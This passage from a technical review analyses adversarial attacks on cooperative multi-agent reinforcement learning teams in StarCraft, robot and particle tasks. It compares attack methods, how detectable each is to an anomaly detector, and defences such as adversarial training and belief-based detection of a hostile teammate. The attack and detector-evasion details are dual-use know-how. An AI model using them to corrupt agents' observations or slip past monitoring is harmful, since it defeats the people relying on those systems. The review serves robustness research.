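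The case is stronger on 11m, where the surviving Marines of a QMIX team would have to have lost about half their health before the prediction changed. The original 10m_vs_11m map also provides a direct test, because its ten Marines fight eleven with no traitor. Samvelyan and colleagues report that QMIX wins 97% of those battles. With a hostile eleventh Marine nominally on its side, QMIX won 6.25%. Guo and colleagues make this comparison as evidence of how vulnerable the teams are.

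However, one group of ten trained as a team of ten, while the other trained as part of a team of eleven and then had to manage without one member. The comparison therefore shows that ten Marines can beat eleven, but not that the second group had learned how to do it.

The remaining Marines can also lose without playing very badly. Samvelyan and colleagues' crude script wins 90% of battles on 2s3z but only 12% on 10m_vs_11m. QMIX wins more often on 10m_vs_11m because of its finer play, so a team that loses that finer play and is one Marine short will usually be beaten.

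### Damage without kills

The average rewards in the action test give a clue about what goes wrong, because subtracting the bonuses from them gives the damage each team did. Marines have 45 health and no shields, so on 11m one point of reward equals 40.25 original points. The table expresses the damage as a number of average enemy units. For QMIX on 11m, it leaves out the two wins.

| Team with a traitor | Damage done, in enemy units | Enemies killed |
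|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 11m, QMIX | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 11m, MAPPO | 8.0 | 6.3 |

A team with perfect focus fire kills one enemy before attacking the next, so its two figures should differ by less than one. Here they differ by 1.6 to 2.9, because the teams spread their damage over many enemies and left most of them wounded. Some of the damage on 2s3z may have been to regrown shields, but the gap is just as clear on 11m, where the units are Marines and have no shields.

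A wounded enemy shoots as hard as a healthy one, so damage that doesn't kill earns reward but doesn't reduce the fire the team takes. This helps explain how a team can do well over half of the necessary damage and never win.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues' QMIX team lost one of its 32 unattacked battles on 2s3z. If the team earned 20 points in each of the other 31, it earned about 11.7 in the defeat, which corresponds to 3.7 units' worth of damage, and it killed three enemies. A single battle proves little, but the team turned damage into kills much more efficiently in this one than it did with a traitor.

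### Unfamiliar situations

The other four agents stop concentrating their fire even though their networks are unchanged and their observations are accurate. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues propose in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a hostile agent's behavior pushes its teammates' networks "off distribution", into situations unlike those in their training. A trained 2s3z team has rarely, if ever, faced five healthy enemies with one Stalker gone from the start, so its agents' Q-values are unreliable in that situation.

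Liu and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a formula. If $m$ is the hostile agent and $-m$ stands for its teammates, the attacker looks for actions $a^{*m}$ that maximize

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Bigl(p(a_t^{-m} \mid a_t^m, s_t)\,\Big\|\,p(a_t^{-m} \mid a_t^{*m}, s_t)\Bigr).$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The formula compares what the teammates would do if agent $m$ behaved normally with what they would do after its hostile action. A large value means the hostile action changes their behavior a lot.

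They tested four ways of controlling one Marine on the 3m map, where three Marines fight three. The random attack takes actions from an arbitrary policy at randomly chosen steps. The strategically timed attack interferes only when the Marine's own policy strongly prefers one action. The zero-sum attack trains a policy to minimize the team's reward, much like OW. Only the counterfactual attack aims at the KL divergence, by training a policy to disturb the teammates as much as possible. These are the QMIX team's win rates when the attacker had access to the agents' policies:

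| Share of steps attacked | Random | Strategically timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 25% | 32% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| 75% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lost firepower doesn't easily explain the 25% row. A Marine that wastes a quarter of its steps reduces the shooting of a team of three by about a twelfth, yet the random attack removed two thirds of the wins. By Lanchester's law, 2.75 Marines need to be only about 1.19 times as effective individually to beat three. The true loss of firepower is probably more than a twelfth, since a Marine that steps out of range needs time to walk back, but it would have to be several times that to explain the result.

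The comparison between attacks gives the off-distribution theory less support. If disturbing the teammates were the main cause of defeat, the counterfactual attack should outperform the others, but the strategically timed attack, which ignores the teammates, does at least as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual attack is weakened by errors in predicting the teammates' actions, which build up over several steps. That may be right, but it leaves the theory without a clear test, and they report no measurements of the networks' activations.

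Their replays show both harmful reactions and a lack of reaction. Under the counterfactual attack, the hostile Marine sometimes drew a teammate into attacking the enemy and then ran away. In a simpler task, where three agents each have to cover a different landmark, the hostile agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached one. The teammate then stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. In another task, two agents cover two landmarks to conceal from an opponent which one is the target. When the hostile agent abandoned the decoy, its partner carried on as if nothing had happened. (Liu and colleagues trained the agents in these two tasks with a method other than QMIX.)

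### Teammates who look dead

Once the misled Stalker is out of sight, its teammates observe only zeros for it, as they would if it were dead. If they could tell the difference, they might retreat towards it or wait for it. On SMAC, agents cannot learn to do this from the current observation alone, although an agent with a memory might recall whether the Stalker was healthy when last in view.

This can't be the main explanation. Knowing that the Stalker is alive would not make it fight, and a retreat would only help if the Stalker came back. The zeros also make the situation less unusual for the networks than it might be, because agents see dead teammates in many ordinary battles, but the combination of a missing Stalker and an undamaged enemy army is unusual.

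### Teammates who hardly react

Alternatively, the teammates may barely respond to the Stalker's absence. Ellis and colleagues trained "open-loop" policies, which ignore the battlefield and repeat much the same sequence of actions in every battle. On 2s3z, open-loop MAPPO won as often as ordinary MAPPO, which sees everything a SMAC agent normally sees. An agent can therefore win on this map without observing its teammates.

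A fixed routine would produce the pattern of damage without kills. Suppose five units face five enemies with 150 health each. Each unit does 10 points of damage per step, and the team shoots each enemy for three steps before moving on to the next. Five units firing would kill each enemy, but four do only 120 points of damage and leave it with 30 health. At the end of the routine, the team has done 80% of the necessary damage without killing any enemies, and all five have been shooting at it throughout.

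Real agents aren't this rigid, and the evidence that QMIX teams behave this way on 2s3z is indirect. Ellis and colleagues didn't train open-loop QMIX on that map because open-loop MAPPO had already fully solved it. A fixed routine can therefore win there, but a trained QMIX team may still rely on its observations.

They also tried to predict the team value of trained QMIX teams with every feature of the battlefield hidden. For most of a battle the error was only 5 to 10% of the average value, rising to about 15% at its peak. This shows that the battles unfold in nearly the same way each time. It is weaker evidence of how the agents choose their actions, because two actions can differ in value by much less than 5%, and the choice between them may still depend on the observation.

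The two theories differ on how the teammates respond to the missing Stalker. If unfamiliar situations are to blame, they react, but badly, whereas teammates following a routine hardly react and keep shooting as if the Stalker were there. Both faults would come from training on battles that are too much alike, and both would scatter the team's fire. The wounded survivors fit the routine slightly better, since a routine that counts on the Stalker's damage would leave enemies wounded without it, but a confused team could easily do the same.

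### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by removing one Stalker from a trained 2s3z team at the first step and varying what the other four agents observe. In one set of battles, the four agents would receive true observations, with zeros for the missing Stalker. In another, the researchers would replace those zeros with the Stalker's entries from the same step of a recorded normal battle, so that the four appeared to have their usual teammate. The team would have the same firepower in both sets. A third set would use a new team of one Stalker and three Zealots, trained against the full enemy army, to find out what four well-prepared units can achieve.

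| Explanation | New team of four | Original four, Stalker shown as present | Do the four act differently when it is shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost firepower | Loses | Loses | Either |
| Unfamiliar situation | Often wins | Wins more than with true observations | Often |
| Fixed routine | Often wins | Does as badly as with true observations | Rarely |

To fill in the last column, the experimenter could give the agents' networks both versions of the same observation and count how often the chosen action changes. This count matters because the win rate might stay low even if the agents react strongly to the false Stalker. Their reaction could hurt the team, for example if a Zealot moves forward to fight alongside a unit that isn't there.

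Another set of battles could keep the Stalker on the map but out of sight from the first step. Its teammates would receive the same zeros as when it was removed, so any further harm from a hostile Stalker would have to come from what it does while they can see it, such as luring them away. Testing whether it matters that a distant teammate looks dead would take more work. The agents would need an extra input that distinguishes distant teammates from dead ones. To learn to use it, they would have to train in battles where teammates sometimes wander off.

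## Later tests of the attack on other maps and teams

Lin and colleagues attacked a QMIX team on a single map, and their paper doesn't link to runnable code. No later study seems to have repeated the whole experiment. Two groups have run versions of the attack on their own StarCraft teams, one of them on the 2s3z map, and a third group adapted it to simulated robots. Other researchers, including Zhu and colleagues with their MinMax attack, kept the two-step design but tested only their own attacks. Liu and colleagues link to code, but only for attacks that control a unit's actions directly.

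In the original study, Lin and colleagues give two win rates for the unattacked team, 98.9% in their abstract and 99.80% in a table that covers 500 games. The 98.9% must come from other games or from an average, because no whole number of wins in 500 or 100 games gives that figure. The difference between the two rates is small compared with the drop to zero under attack.

### One misled Stalker on 2s3z again

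He, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. They attacked QMIX teams on 2s3z by altering one Stalker's observations, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They were mainly interested in a new attack, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), which they had developed for single agents.

AAT uses a transformer, a type of network that processes sequences. It takes the recent history of observations, actions and perturbations, in windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and outputs the next perturbation, so it needs no search during the battle. The longest window would cover about ten seconds of play on 2s3z. Unlike AAT, d-JSMA treats every step separately.

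AAT learns from records of earlier attacks, which may contain many poor perturbations. To favor the good ones, He and colleagues estimate each perturbation's advantage $A$, the amount by which it beats a benchmark for the same situation. They then limit extreme values:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91, so a single badly overestimated value can't dominate training.

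On 2s3z, AAT lowered the team's reward and win rate more than five attacks from single-agent research did. It also lowered the reward more than a method that He and colleagues label "FGSMLW", which is apparently it-FGSM with local worst targets. They do not claim that AAT lowered the win rate more than this method did. They present these results in a chart without giving numbers, so the size of the differences is unclear.

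This is independent evidence that misleading one Stalker harms a QMIX team on this map. It does not show that AAT is stronger than the best attack from 2020, because the original team still won about 7% of its battles under it-FGSM with local worst, but none under d-JSMA.

### Four other StarCraft maps

Chen and colleagues re-ran the 2020 attack in November 2025 as a baseline for their own attack, AdapAM. They used four maps with larger teams than 2s3z. On 1c3s5z, the team has one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots, and on 8m it has eight Marines. On bane_vs_bane, each side has 24 small units that fight at close range. On 27m_vs_30m, 27 Marines fight 30.

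The tests covered teams trained with ordinary QMIX and teams trained with ROMANCE, a method that exposes a team to varied attackers during training. Each cell gives the win rate, with the average reward in brackets.

| Map | QMIX, no attack | QMIX, 2020 attack | QMIX, AdapAM | ROMANCE, no attack | ROMANCE, 2020 attack | ROMANCE, AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% (20.00) | 25% (13.68) | 0% (9.02) | 91% (19.06) | 29% (14.80) | 0% (9.12) |
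| 8m | 100% (20.00) | 32% (14.56) | 0% (9.57) | 94% (19.28) | 37% (15.08) | 0% (9.80) |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% (20.00) | 43% (16.02) | 22% (13.21) | 90% (18.79) | 38% (15.70) | 24% (13.73) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% (19.24) | 47% (16.78) | 28% (13.87) | 84% (18.55) | 45% (16.24) | 29% (14.33) |

The 2020 attack reduced the QMIX teams' wins by half to three quarters. That is a large drop from misleading one unit, especially in a team of 27, but much smaller than the drop on 2s3z, where the team lost every game.

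Chen and colleagues describe their version as a JSMA-based attack on a default, fixed agent. They don't say which unit that agent controlled, which rule chose the target actions, or how many battles they ran. The choice of unit could matter a lot on 1c3s5z, because the team has five Zealots but only one Colossus.

They also tested Li and colleagues' attack, which gives one fixed unit harmful orders directly. The QMIX teams still won 17%, 25%, 36% and 39% of their battles, in the order of the table, only 7 or 8 points less than under the 2020 attack on each map. Direct orders avoid the risk that a search for an altered observation fails. If both attacks used the same unit and equally harmful target actions, failed searches explain only a small part of the teams' wins under the 2020 attack. The main reason for those wins is that the teams could still win some battles with one unit working against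 them.

ROMANCE made no measurable difference to the average win rate under the 2020 attack. Across the four maps, both kinds of team won about 37% of their battles when attacked, although the ROMANCE teams won less often without the attack (90%, compared with 98.5%). Under attack, the ROMANCE teams did slightly better on the two smaller maps and slightly worse on the two larger ones, by at most 5 percentage points.

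The re-run also covered two football tasks and two tasks in which simple particles have to reach landmarks. In football, the 2020 attack cut the QMIX teams' win rate from 100% to 6% in a counterattack and to 21% with three attackers against one defender. ROMANCE teams under the same attack won 13% and 23% of games in these two tasks. Under AdapAM, all four win rates were zero. The particle tasks are scored with negative rewards instead of wins and losses. In the first, the QMIX team's reward fell from −547 to −968 under the 2020 attack and to −1,059 under AdapAM, while the ROMANCE team's rewards under the two attacks were −953 and −1,024. In the second, the QMIX team's reward fell from −9.7 to −35.1 and −38.8, and the ROMANCE team's rewards were −33.7 and −36.5.

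### How AdapAM chooses its victims

AdapAM can pick a new victim at every step. Its selection policy consists of two networks:

$$\pi(i, a \mid s) = C_1(i \mid s)\; C_2(a \mid s, i).$$

The network $C_1$ uses the battle state $s$ to pick a unit $i$, and a second network, $C_2$, picks a target action $a$ for that unit. On 27m_vs_30m, each of 27 units has 36 actions, so a single network that scored every combination would need 972 outputs. With the choice split, $C_1$ needs 27 outputs and $C_2$ needs 36. Chen and colleagues trained both networks with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards varied choices.

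The attack has no access to the victims' networks, so Chen and colleagues trained a proxy to imitate each agent. Another network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish the proxy's choices from the real agent's, and the proxy learned to make that impossible. AdapAM then searches for an altered observation $\tilde{o}$ that minimizes

$$\lVert \tilde{o} - o \rVert_2 + \max\Bigl(\max_{k \ne a} Z_k(\tilde{o}) - Z_a(\tilde{o}),\; 0\Bigr),$$

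where $Z_k$ is the proxy's score for action $k$. The first term, the Euclidean distance, keeps the change small. The second is the target action's deficit against its highest-scoring rival, and it drops to zero once the target leads. It has an advantage over d-JSMA's saliency score, which adds up all the rivals and so can favor a step that helps the leading one.

As printed, the formula gives both terms equal weight, so the search would leave the observation unchanged whenever moving it by 1 closed the gap by less than 1. The original method has an adjustable weight, which Chen and colleagues presumably also used. They cite a 100% success rate for this kind of search, but that can only hold for the network whose gradients it follows, which here is the proxy. If the proxy imitates an agent badly, the real agent may respond differently.

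Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, but the term applies only to the victims' networks. The selection policy takes the full state of the battle as input and learns from the team's reward. The attacker alters only one unit's observation at a time but must be able to alter any unit's. An intruder who controls a single node, as in Lin and colleagues' scenario, could not do this.

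On the two large maps, an attack that randomly changed every unit's observation harmed both QMIX and ROMANCE teams more than AdapAM did. Under the random attack, QMIX teams won 16% and 23% of their battles, and ROMANCE teams won 21% and 25%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless claim that AdapAM was stronger against robust teams in all cases.

### How visible the two attacks are

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks by the largest change to any input and by how easily a detector noticed them. The detector predicts which actions the agents would normally take and flags unlikely ones. These are the results for QMIX teams:

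| Task | Largest change, AdapAM | Largest change, 2020 attack | F1 score, AdapAM | F1 score, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 8m | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| bane_vs_bane | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Football, counterattack | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
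| Particles, spread | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Particles, reference | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

AdapAM makes smaller changes and is harder to detect in every task. The attack on all units is the easiest to detect, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.92. AdapAM's lead over the 2020 attack is widest on the two large maps, probably because it can spread its interference over many units, so no single unit behaves strangely for long.

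The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks that set off an alarm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An F1 score of 0.66 may be no better than raising the alarm every time. If half of the test cases were attacks, a detector that did so would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Chen and colleagues don't give the share of attacks in their test, so readers can use the scores to rank the attacks but not to judge how good the detector is.

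### An earlier attack with changing victims

Before AdapAM, Zhou and Liu (2023) introduced RTCA, which also switches victims during a battle, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, RTCA looks for the victims and target actions that give the lowest estimate of the team's future reward. Zhou and Liu cite the 2020 attack but did not re-run it.

The attack uses differential evolution, which starts with 400 random candidates. It repeatedly makes new candidates by adding half the difference between two old ones to a third, and keeps those that do better. This search is unnecessary for one victim on 2s3z, where five units with at most ten available actions each give only 50 combinations of unit and action, few enough for the attacker to check them all. With two victims on 27m_vs_30m, there would be about 430,000 combinations.

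Zhou and Liu share Lin and colleagues' doubts about QMIX's own team value, which assumes perfect play from the next step on. They trained a replacement with a method called Sarsa, whose target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, \tilde{Q}(s', \mathbf{a}').$$

Here $\mathbf{a}'$ is the combination of actions that the agents actually take next, instead of the best one. The agents sometimes acted at random during this training, so the estimates allow for occasional mistakes, but not for a unit that misbehaves throughout the battle.

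Zhou and Liu also tried choosing the one victim and its action with QMIX's own value instead of the Sarsa value, which made no consistent difference. On 2s3z, the QMIX team won 52% of its battles with either value. On 8m, QMIX's value made the attack stronger, and the team won 74% of its battles instead of 84%. On 3s5z, it made the attack weaker, and the team won 48% instead of 32%.

RTCA alters the observation with a single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), towards the target action and away from the original one. No input may change by more than 0.1. The table gives the win rates of QMIX teams. The plain FGSM attack chooses no target action and picks victims at random at each step.

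| Map | No attack | FGSM, one victim | RTCA, one victim | FGSM, two victims | RTCA, two victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 97% | 90% | 84% | 42% | 29% |
| 2s3z | 97% | 65% | 52% | 13% | 10% |
| 3s5z | 90% | 65% | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| 3s6z | 90% | 61% | 35% | 6% | 6% |

With one victim, the teams won 32% to 84% of their battles under RTCA and 61% to 90% under plain FGSM. Adding a second victim made a much bigger difference than the choice of attack. Random noise of the same size had no effect on teams with one victim, which won every battle on 8m and 2s3z.

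Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space*, with an attack called AMCA. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, AMCA uses gradient information and differential evolution to find the critical agents and their worst joint actions. Zhou and colleagues report stronger effects than existing methods in three environments, two of them related to industry. Their abstract doesn't name those methods, so it provides no evidence about the 2020 attack. d-JSMA could not run unchanged with continuous actions, because it needs a list of separate actions to choose from.

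Chen and colleagues compared AMCA with the 2020 attack on StarCraft. On each of four maps, their QMIX teams won fewer battles under AMCA (0%, 17%, 30% and 31%) than under the 2020 attack.

### An adaptation to simulated robots

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, adapted the 2020 attack to robots whose joints are divided among several agents. They trained a harmful policy for one agent over a million steps, much as OW does. They then used iterative FGSM to alter that agent's observation until the agent's output came close to the harmful action. They did not use d-JSMA because the actions are continuous forces.

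Pham and colleagues' own attack, c-MBA, uses a network that predicts the next state from the current state and actions, instead of a harmful policy. It searches for the perturbation that brings the predicted state closest to a failure, such as a robot that has stopped moving forward. They consider this more practical because the network can be crude. In one test, training the network briefly on 200,000 samples worked about as well as training it for much longer on a million.

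The adapted attack was also effective on Ant, a four-legged robot with one agent per leg. With changes to each input limited to 0.05, c-MBA reduced the reward on average by 66% more than the adapted attack and by 503% more than Gaussian noise, so the adapted attack reduced it about 3.6 times as much as noise did.

The attack did less well in other environments. On HalfCheetah, a running robot controlled by six agents, Pham and colleagues limited the L1 norm of the change in observations to 1. c-MBA's advantage over the adapted attack reached 156%, but its advantage over Gaussian noise never exceeded 37%, so in at least one case noise did more harm than the adapted attack. In a particle task, the harmful policy could not lower the team's reward effectively even during training. The attack therefore failed at its first step, choosing harmful actions, and a better perturbation would not fix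 that.

### Why the losses differ

The three sets of StarCraft results with numbers come from quite different tests:

| Test | Maps | Misled units | Size of the changes | Battles | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, d-JSMA | 2s3z | One fixed Stalker | Average L1 norm of 8.33 with OWR | 100 | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, re-run | Four, with 8 to 27 allied units | One fixed unit | Largest change averages 0.15 to 0.23 | Not given | 25–47% |
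| Zhou and Liu, RTCA | Four, with 5 to 9 allied units | One, can change every step | At most 0.1 per input | 32 | 32–84% |

A larger team should suffer less from losing one unit. By Lanchester's square law, losing one unit out of five raises the skill a team needs to win by 56%. The figure is 31% for a team of eight, 27% for nine, 9% for 24 and 8% for 27. The re-run roughly fits this, since the two largest teams kept the most wins. But size can't explain all the results. With one hostile Marine, Guo and colleagues' QMIX team of eleven won 6% of its battles, while a team of eight in the re-run won 32%. RTCA also did far more harm on 3s5z than on 8m, although both teams have eight units.

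**Fixed or changing victim.** An attacker who is free to change victims can also keep the same one, so with a good enough policy this freedom can't weaken the attack. Switching at random can weaken it, because a single wrong step is easily undone. Under plain FGSM, the team still won 65% of battles on 2s3z when the victim changed at random, compared with 28.7% when Lin and colleagues attacked only one Stalker, though the size of the perturbations may also have differed.

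Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern in robot experiments, where attacking randomly chosen agents usually did less harm than attacking the best fixed ones. On HalfCheetah, attacking agents selected by a learned method reduced the reward by 33% more than attacking fixed agents and by 80% more than attacking random ones. RTCA does not pick victims at random, but it scores each choice as if the team would return to nearly normal play afterwards. It may therefore switch victims when continuing to attack the same one would do more harm.

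Lin and colleagues let a single step change an input by as much as 0.9. When they reduced the step to 0.1, the team won 83% of its battles under their OW attack. RTCA takes only one step and can never change an input by more than 0.1, which is probably the main reason the team still won 52% of its battles under RTCA on the same map.

The re-run also made small changes, if its averages of 0.15 to 0.23 are comparable. Chen and colleagues' formula for the largest change omits the absolute value, probably by mistake. Taken literally, it would ignore every input that the attack lowered. Larger changes might have helped the re-run somewhat, but Li and colleagues' attack, which needs no perturbation, left teams with nearly as many wins on the same maps.

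Zhou and Liu trained their teams for two million steps, while Chen and colleagues don't say how long they trained theirs. Undertraining is unlikely to explain the gap on 2s3z, because Zhou and Liu's QMIX team won 97% of its normal battles there. But teams that play equally well can still differ in robustness. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that stopping training early consistently helped and that sharing one set of weights among the agents, as SMAC teams usually do, could hurt.

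The attack's effect also depends on how the team was trained. On 3s5z, when RTCA attacked one agent, a team trained with QMIX won 32% of its battles and one trained with VDN, an older method that adds up the agents' values, won 6%. Without an attack, the VDN team won 84%.

**Sampling error.** A team with a true win rate of $p$ loses all of $n$ battles with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest win rate that is still reasonably compatible with a complete defeat:

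$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 battles this is about 3%, and for 32 battles about 9%. The zero for RTCA with two victims on 3s5z is therefore much less certain than the zero for d-JSMA on 2s3z.

Win rates near 50% are even less precise. RTCA's 52% on 2s3z seems to be 16 wins in 31 battles, since no number of wins out of 32 gives 52% after rounding, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 70%. Plain FGSM's 65% would be 20 wins in 31, so RTCA's advantage there could easily be luck. If Chen and colleagues ran 100 battles per setting, the true rate could be 17 to 35% on 1c3s5z, where they report 25%, and 37 to 57% on 27m_vs_30m, where they report 47%. All these ranges are far above 3%, so luck in the test battles can't explain why these teams kept winning and the original team did not.

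These ranges don't account for chance differences in training. Two teams trained identically except for their random starting weights may respond differently to the same attack, and running more battles with one team doesn't show how much teams vary. The ten seeds used by He and colleagues would help if each is a separately trained team, but they could also be ten sets of battles with the same team.

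## Training and monitoring teams against the attack

Lin and colleagues proposed two defences but tested neither. In the first, each agent learns to estimate its teammates' Q-values as well as its own, so it can notice when a teammate keeps choosing low-value actions. In the second, the team trains as if any member might be an adversary. Later researchers built versions of both. Others adapted a simpler defence from single-agent research and attacked the agents during training.

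### Adversarial training of a QMIX team

In ordinary QMIX training, the agents receive true observations. Adversarial training puts an attacker between the game and the agents. At each step the attacker computes altered observations $\tilde{o}$, the agents choose their actions from these, and the game pays whatever reward the actions really earn. QMIX then updates its networks on the altered observations:

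$$L = \Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s', \tilde{o}', \mathbf{a}') - Q_{tot}(s, \tilde{o}, \mathbf{a})\Bigr)^2.$$

If a false observation makes a Stalker walk away from a fight and the team gets less reward, the update lowers the estimated value of walking away when the Stalker receives similar observations. The attacker keeps recomputing its changes to the observations against the current networks. After training, the experimenters test the team with and without an attack, because a team can improve in one condition while getting worse in the other.

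A network is harder to fool if training makes it react less to each input. Suppose it assigns a value of 3.0 to attacking and 2.8 to walking west, and that raising one input lowers the first value and raises the second by the same amount as the input. An attacker who raises that input by just over 0.1 makes walking west the higher-valued action. If training halves both effects, the attacker has to raise the input by just over 0.2.

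Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, compared four training methods on small SMAC maps. The simplest uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as the attacker. Policy regularization also trains under FGSM but adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\sum_i \max\Bigl\{\max_{\tilde{o}^i}\,\max_{a \ne a_*^i} Q_i(\tilde{o}^i, a) - Q_i(\tilde{o}^i, a_*^i),\; -c\Bigr\},$$

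where $a_*^i$ is agent $i$'s preferred action. The penalty shrinks as that action's lead over its closest rival grows, and stops shrinking once the lead reaches $c$, which they set to 10. This could do harm when two actions are about equally good, since the network then has to exaggerate the difference between them.

The other two methods use attackers that learn. In ATLA, a network directly outputs the changes to the observations. PA-AD extends Sun and colleagues' two-step attack from single agents to teams. It learns a target action for each agent, then uses a gradient step to induce that action.

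Guo and colleagues attacked every agent at every step, in training and in testing. They let each input change by at most 0.2 on three maps and 0.05 on 2s3z. Each cell gives the win rate in percent with no attack, then under FGSM, ATLA and PA-AD:

| Training | 2m_vs_1z | 3m | 3s_vs_3z | 2s3z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 0 / 81 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 74 / 0 | 100 / 5 / 90 / 2 |
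| FGSM | 87 / 100 / 100 / 85 | 92 / 97 / 97 / 77 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 84 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 94 |
| Policy regularization | 100 / 94 / 98 / 77 | 34 / 97 / 94 / 82 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 82 | 98 / 95 / 98 / 95 |
| ATLA | 53 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 90 / 0 / 2 / 2 | 100 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 3 / 100 / 13 |
| PA-AD | 100 / 100 / 100 / 98 | 100 / 97 / 90 / 97 | 100 / 98 / 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 / 100 / 97 |

Three of the four methods nearly restored the team's normal win rate on 2s3z. PA-AD did best overall, without hurting performance in clean games on any map. ATLA failed, apparently because its attacker had to learn changes to every input of every agent at once. Guo and colleagues report that ATLA's training became unstable.

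The drop in win rate in games without an attack varied a lot. On 3m, the team trained with policy regularization won 97% of its battles under FGSM but only 34% without an attack, possibly because it had adapted so closely to altered observations that it played poorly with true ones. FGSM training lowered the win rate without an attack by 13 percentage points on 2m_vs_1z and did not lower it on 2s3z.

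These are good results against small changes. But Lin and colleagues' search could move an input by 0.9 in one step, 18 times the limit in the 2s3z tests. Training against small changes may also protect a team only from the kind of search used in training. A network can learn to resist FGSM by flattening its gradients close to the true observation, a problem known as gradient masking. A search that retries with larger steps may get past the flat region. Lin and colleagues suggest that their learned choice of target actions would help an attacker against such defences.

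Large changes also limit what any such training can achieve. Suppose the attacker rewrites a Stalker's observation to match one from a real battle in which the Stalker should retreat. The network can't learn to retreat in the real case and attack in the false one, because its input is the same in both. Only its memory could distinguish the two cases, and the attacker corrupts that too. If the attacker can make changes this large, the team has to cope with a victim that misbehaves.

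### Working out which teammate is hostile

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to judge their teammates during the battle. In computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may fail in any way, including maliciously. In the paper's method, EIR-MAPPO, at most one agent in each battle is hostile, and the others don't know which.

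Each agent $i$ keeps a belief, the probability that each member of the team is hostile given the agent's own history of observations and actions $H^i$:

$$b^i = p(\theta \mid H^i), \qquad \theta^j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if agent } j \text{ is hostile,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a teammate is hostile. The teammate then walks away from the fight, which a hostile agent would do 60% of the time in this situation and a loyal one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the teammate is hostile rises to 57%, and to 94% if the same thing happens again. Agents in a real battle don't know these percentages, so Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate this probability from the agent's history. They could supply the right answers during training because they chose the hostile agent themselves.

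The agent's policy takes this belief as an input, so the agent can cooperate with teammates it trusts and stop relying on one it doesn't. The hostile policy learns at the same time, but faster, so the team always trains against close to the worst case for its current play.

Li and colleagues also trained a version without the belief, called EAR-MAPPO. It prepares agents for a hostile teammate but gives them no way to tell which one it is, so it is close to Lin and colleagues' second proposal. They tested both versions on a StarCraft map where four Marines fight three. Under EAR-MAPPO, a hostile Marine stepped forward and seemed to be coming to help. Two half-healthy teammates fell back to draw the enemy after them, leaving a weaker Marine exposed, and it died. EIR-MAPPO teams kept shooting the same enemy and moved a healthy Marine forward to shield the weak ones. When a learned hostile policy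 fully controlled one Marine, the EIR-MAPPO teams' reward stayed close to the maximum of 20, about as high as when the agents were told who was hostile. In games without an attack, they did as well as ordinary MAPPO teams.

Li and colleagues also added adversarial noise to one agent's observation, with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 per input. EIR-MAPPO withstood it despite never having trained on altered observations. They reason that a false observation can hurt the team only through the action it causes, so a team that can handle bad actions can handle false observations too. RMAAC, a method designed for altered observations, resisted them but failed when an agent's actions were hostile. Across all the attacks in the StarCraft tests, EIR-MAPPO earned on average 25% more reward than the methods it was compared with.

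The task is easier on this map than on 2s3z, because if one of the four Marines turns hostile, the other three still face only three enemies. On 2s3z, the remaining four would face five.

### Training against coordinated attacks

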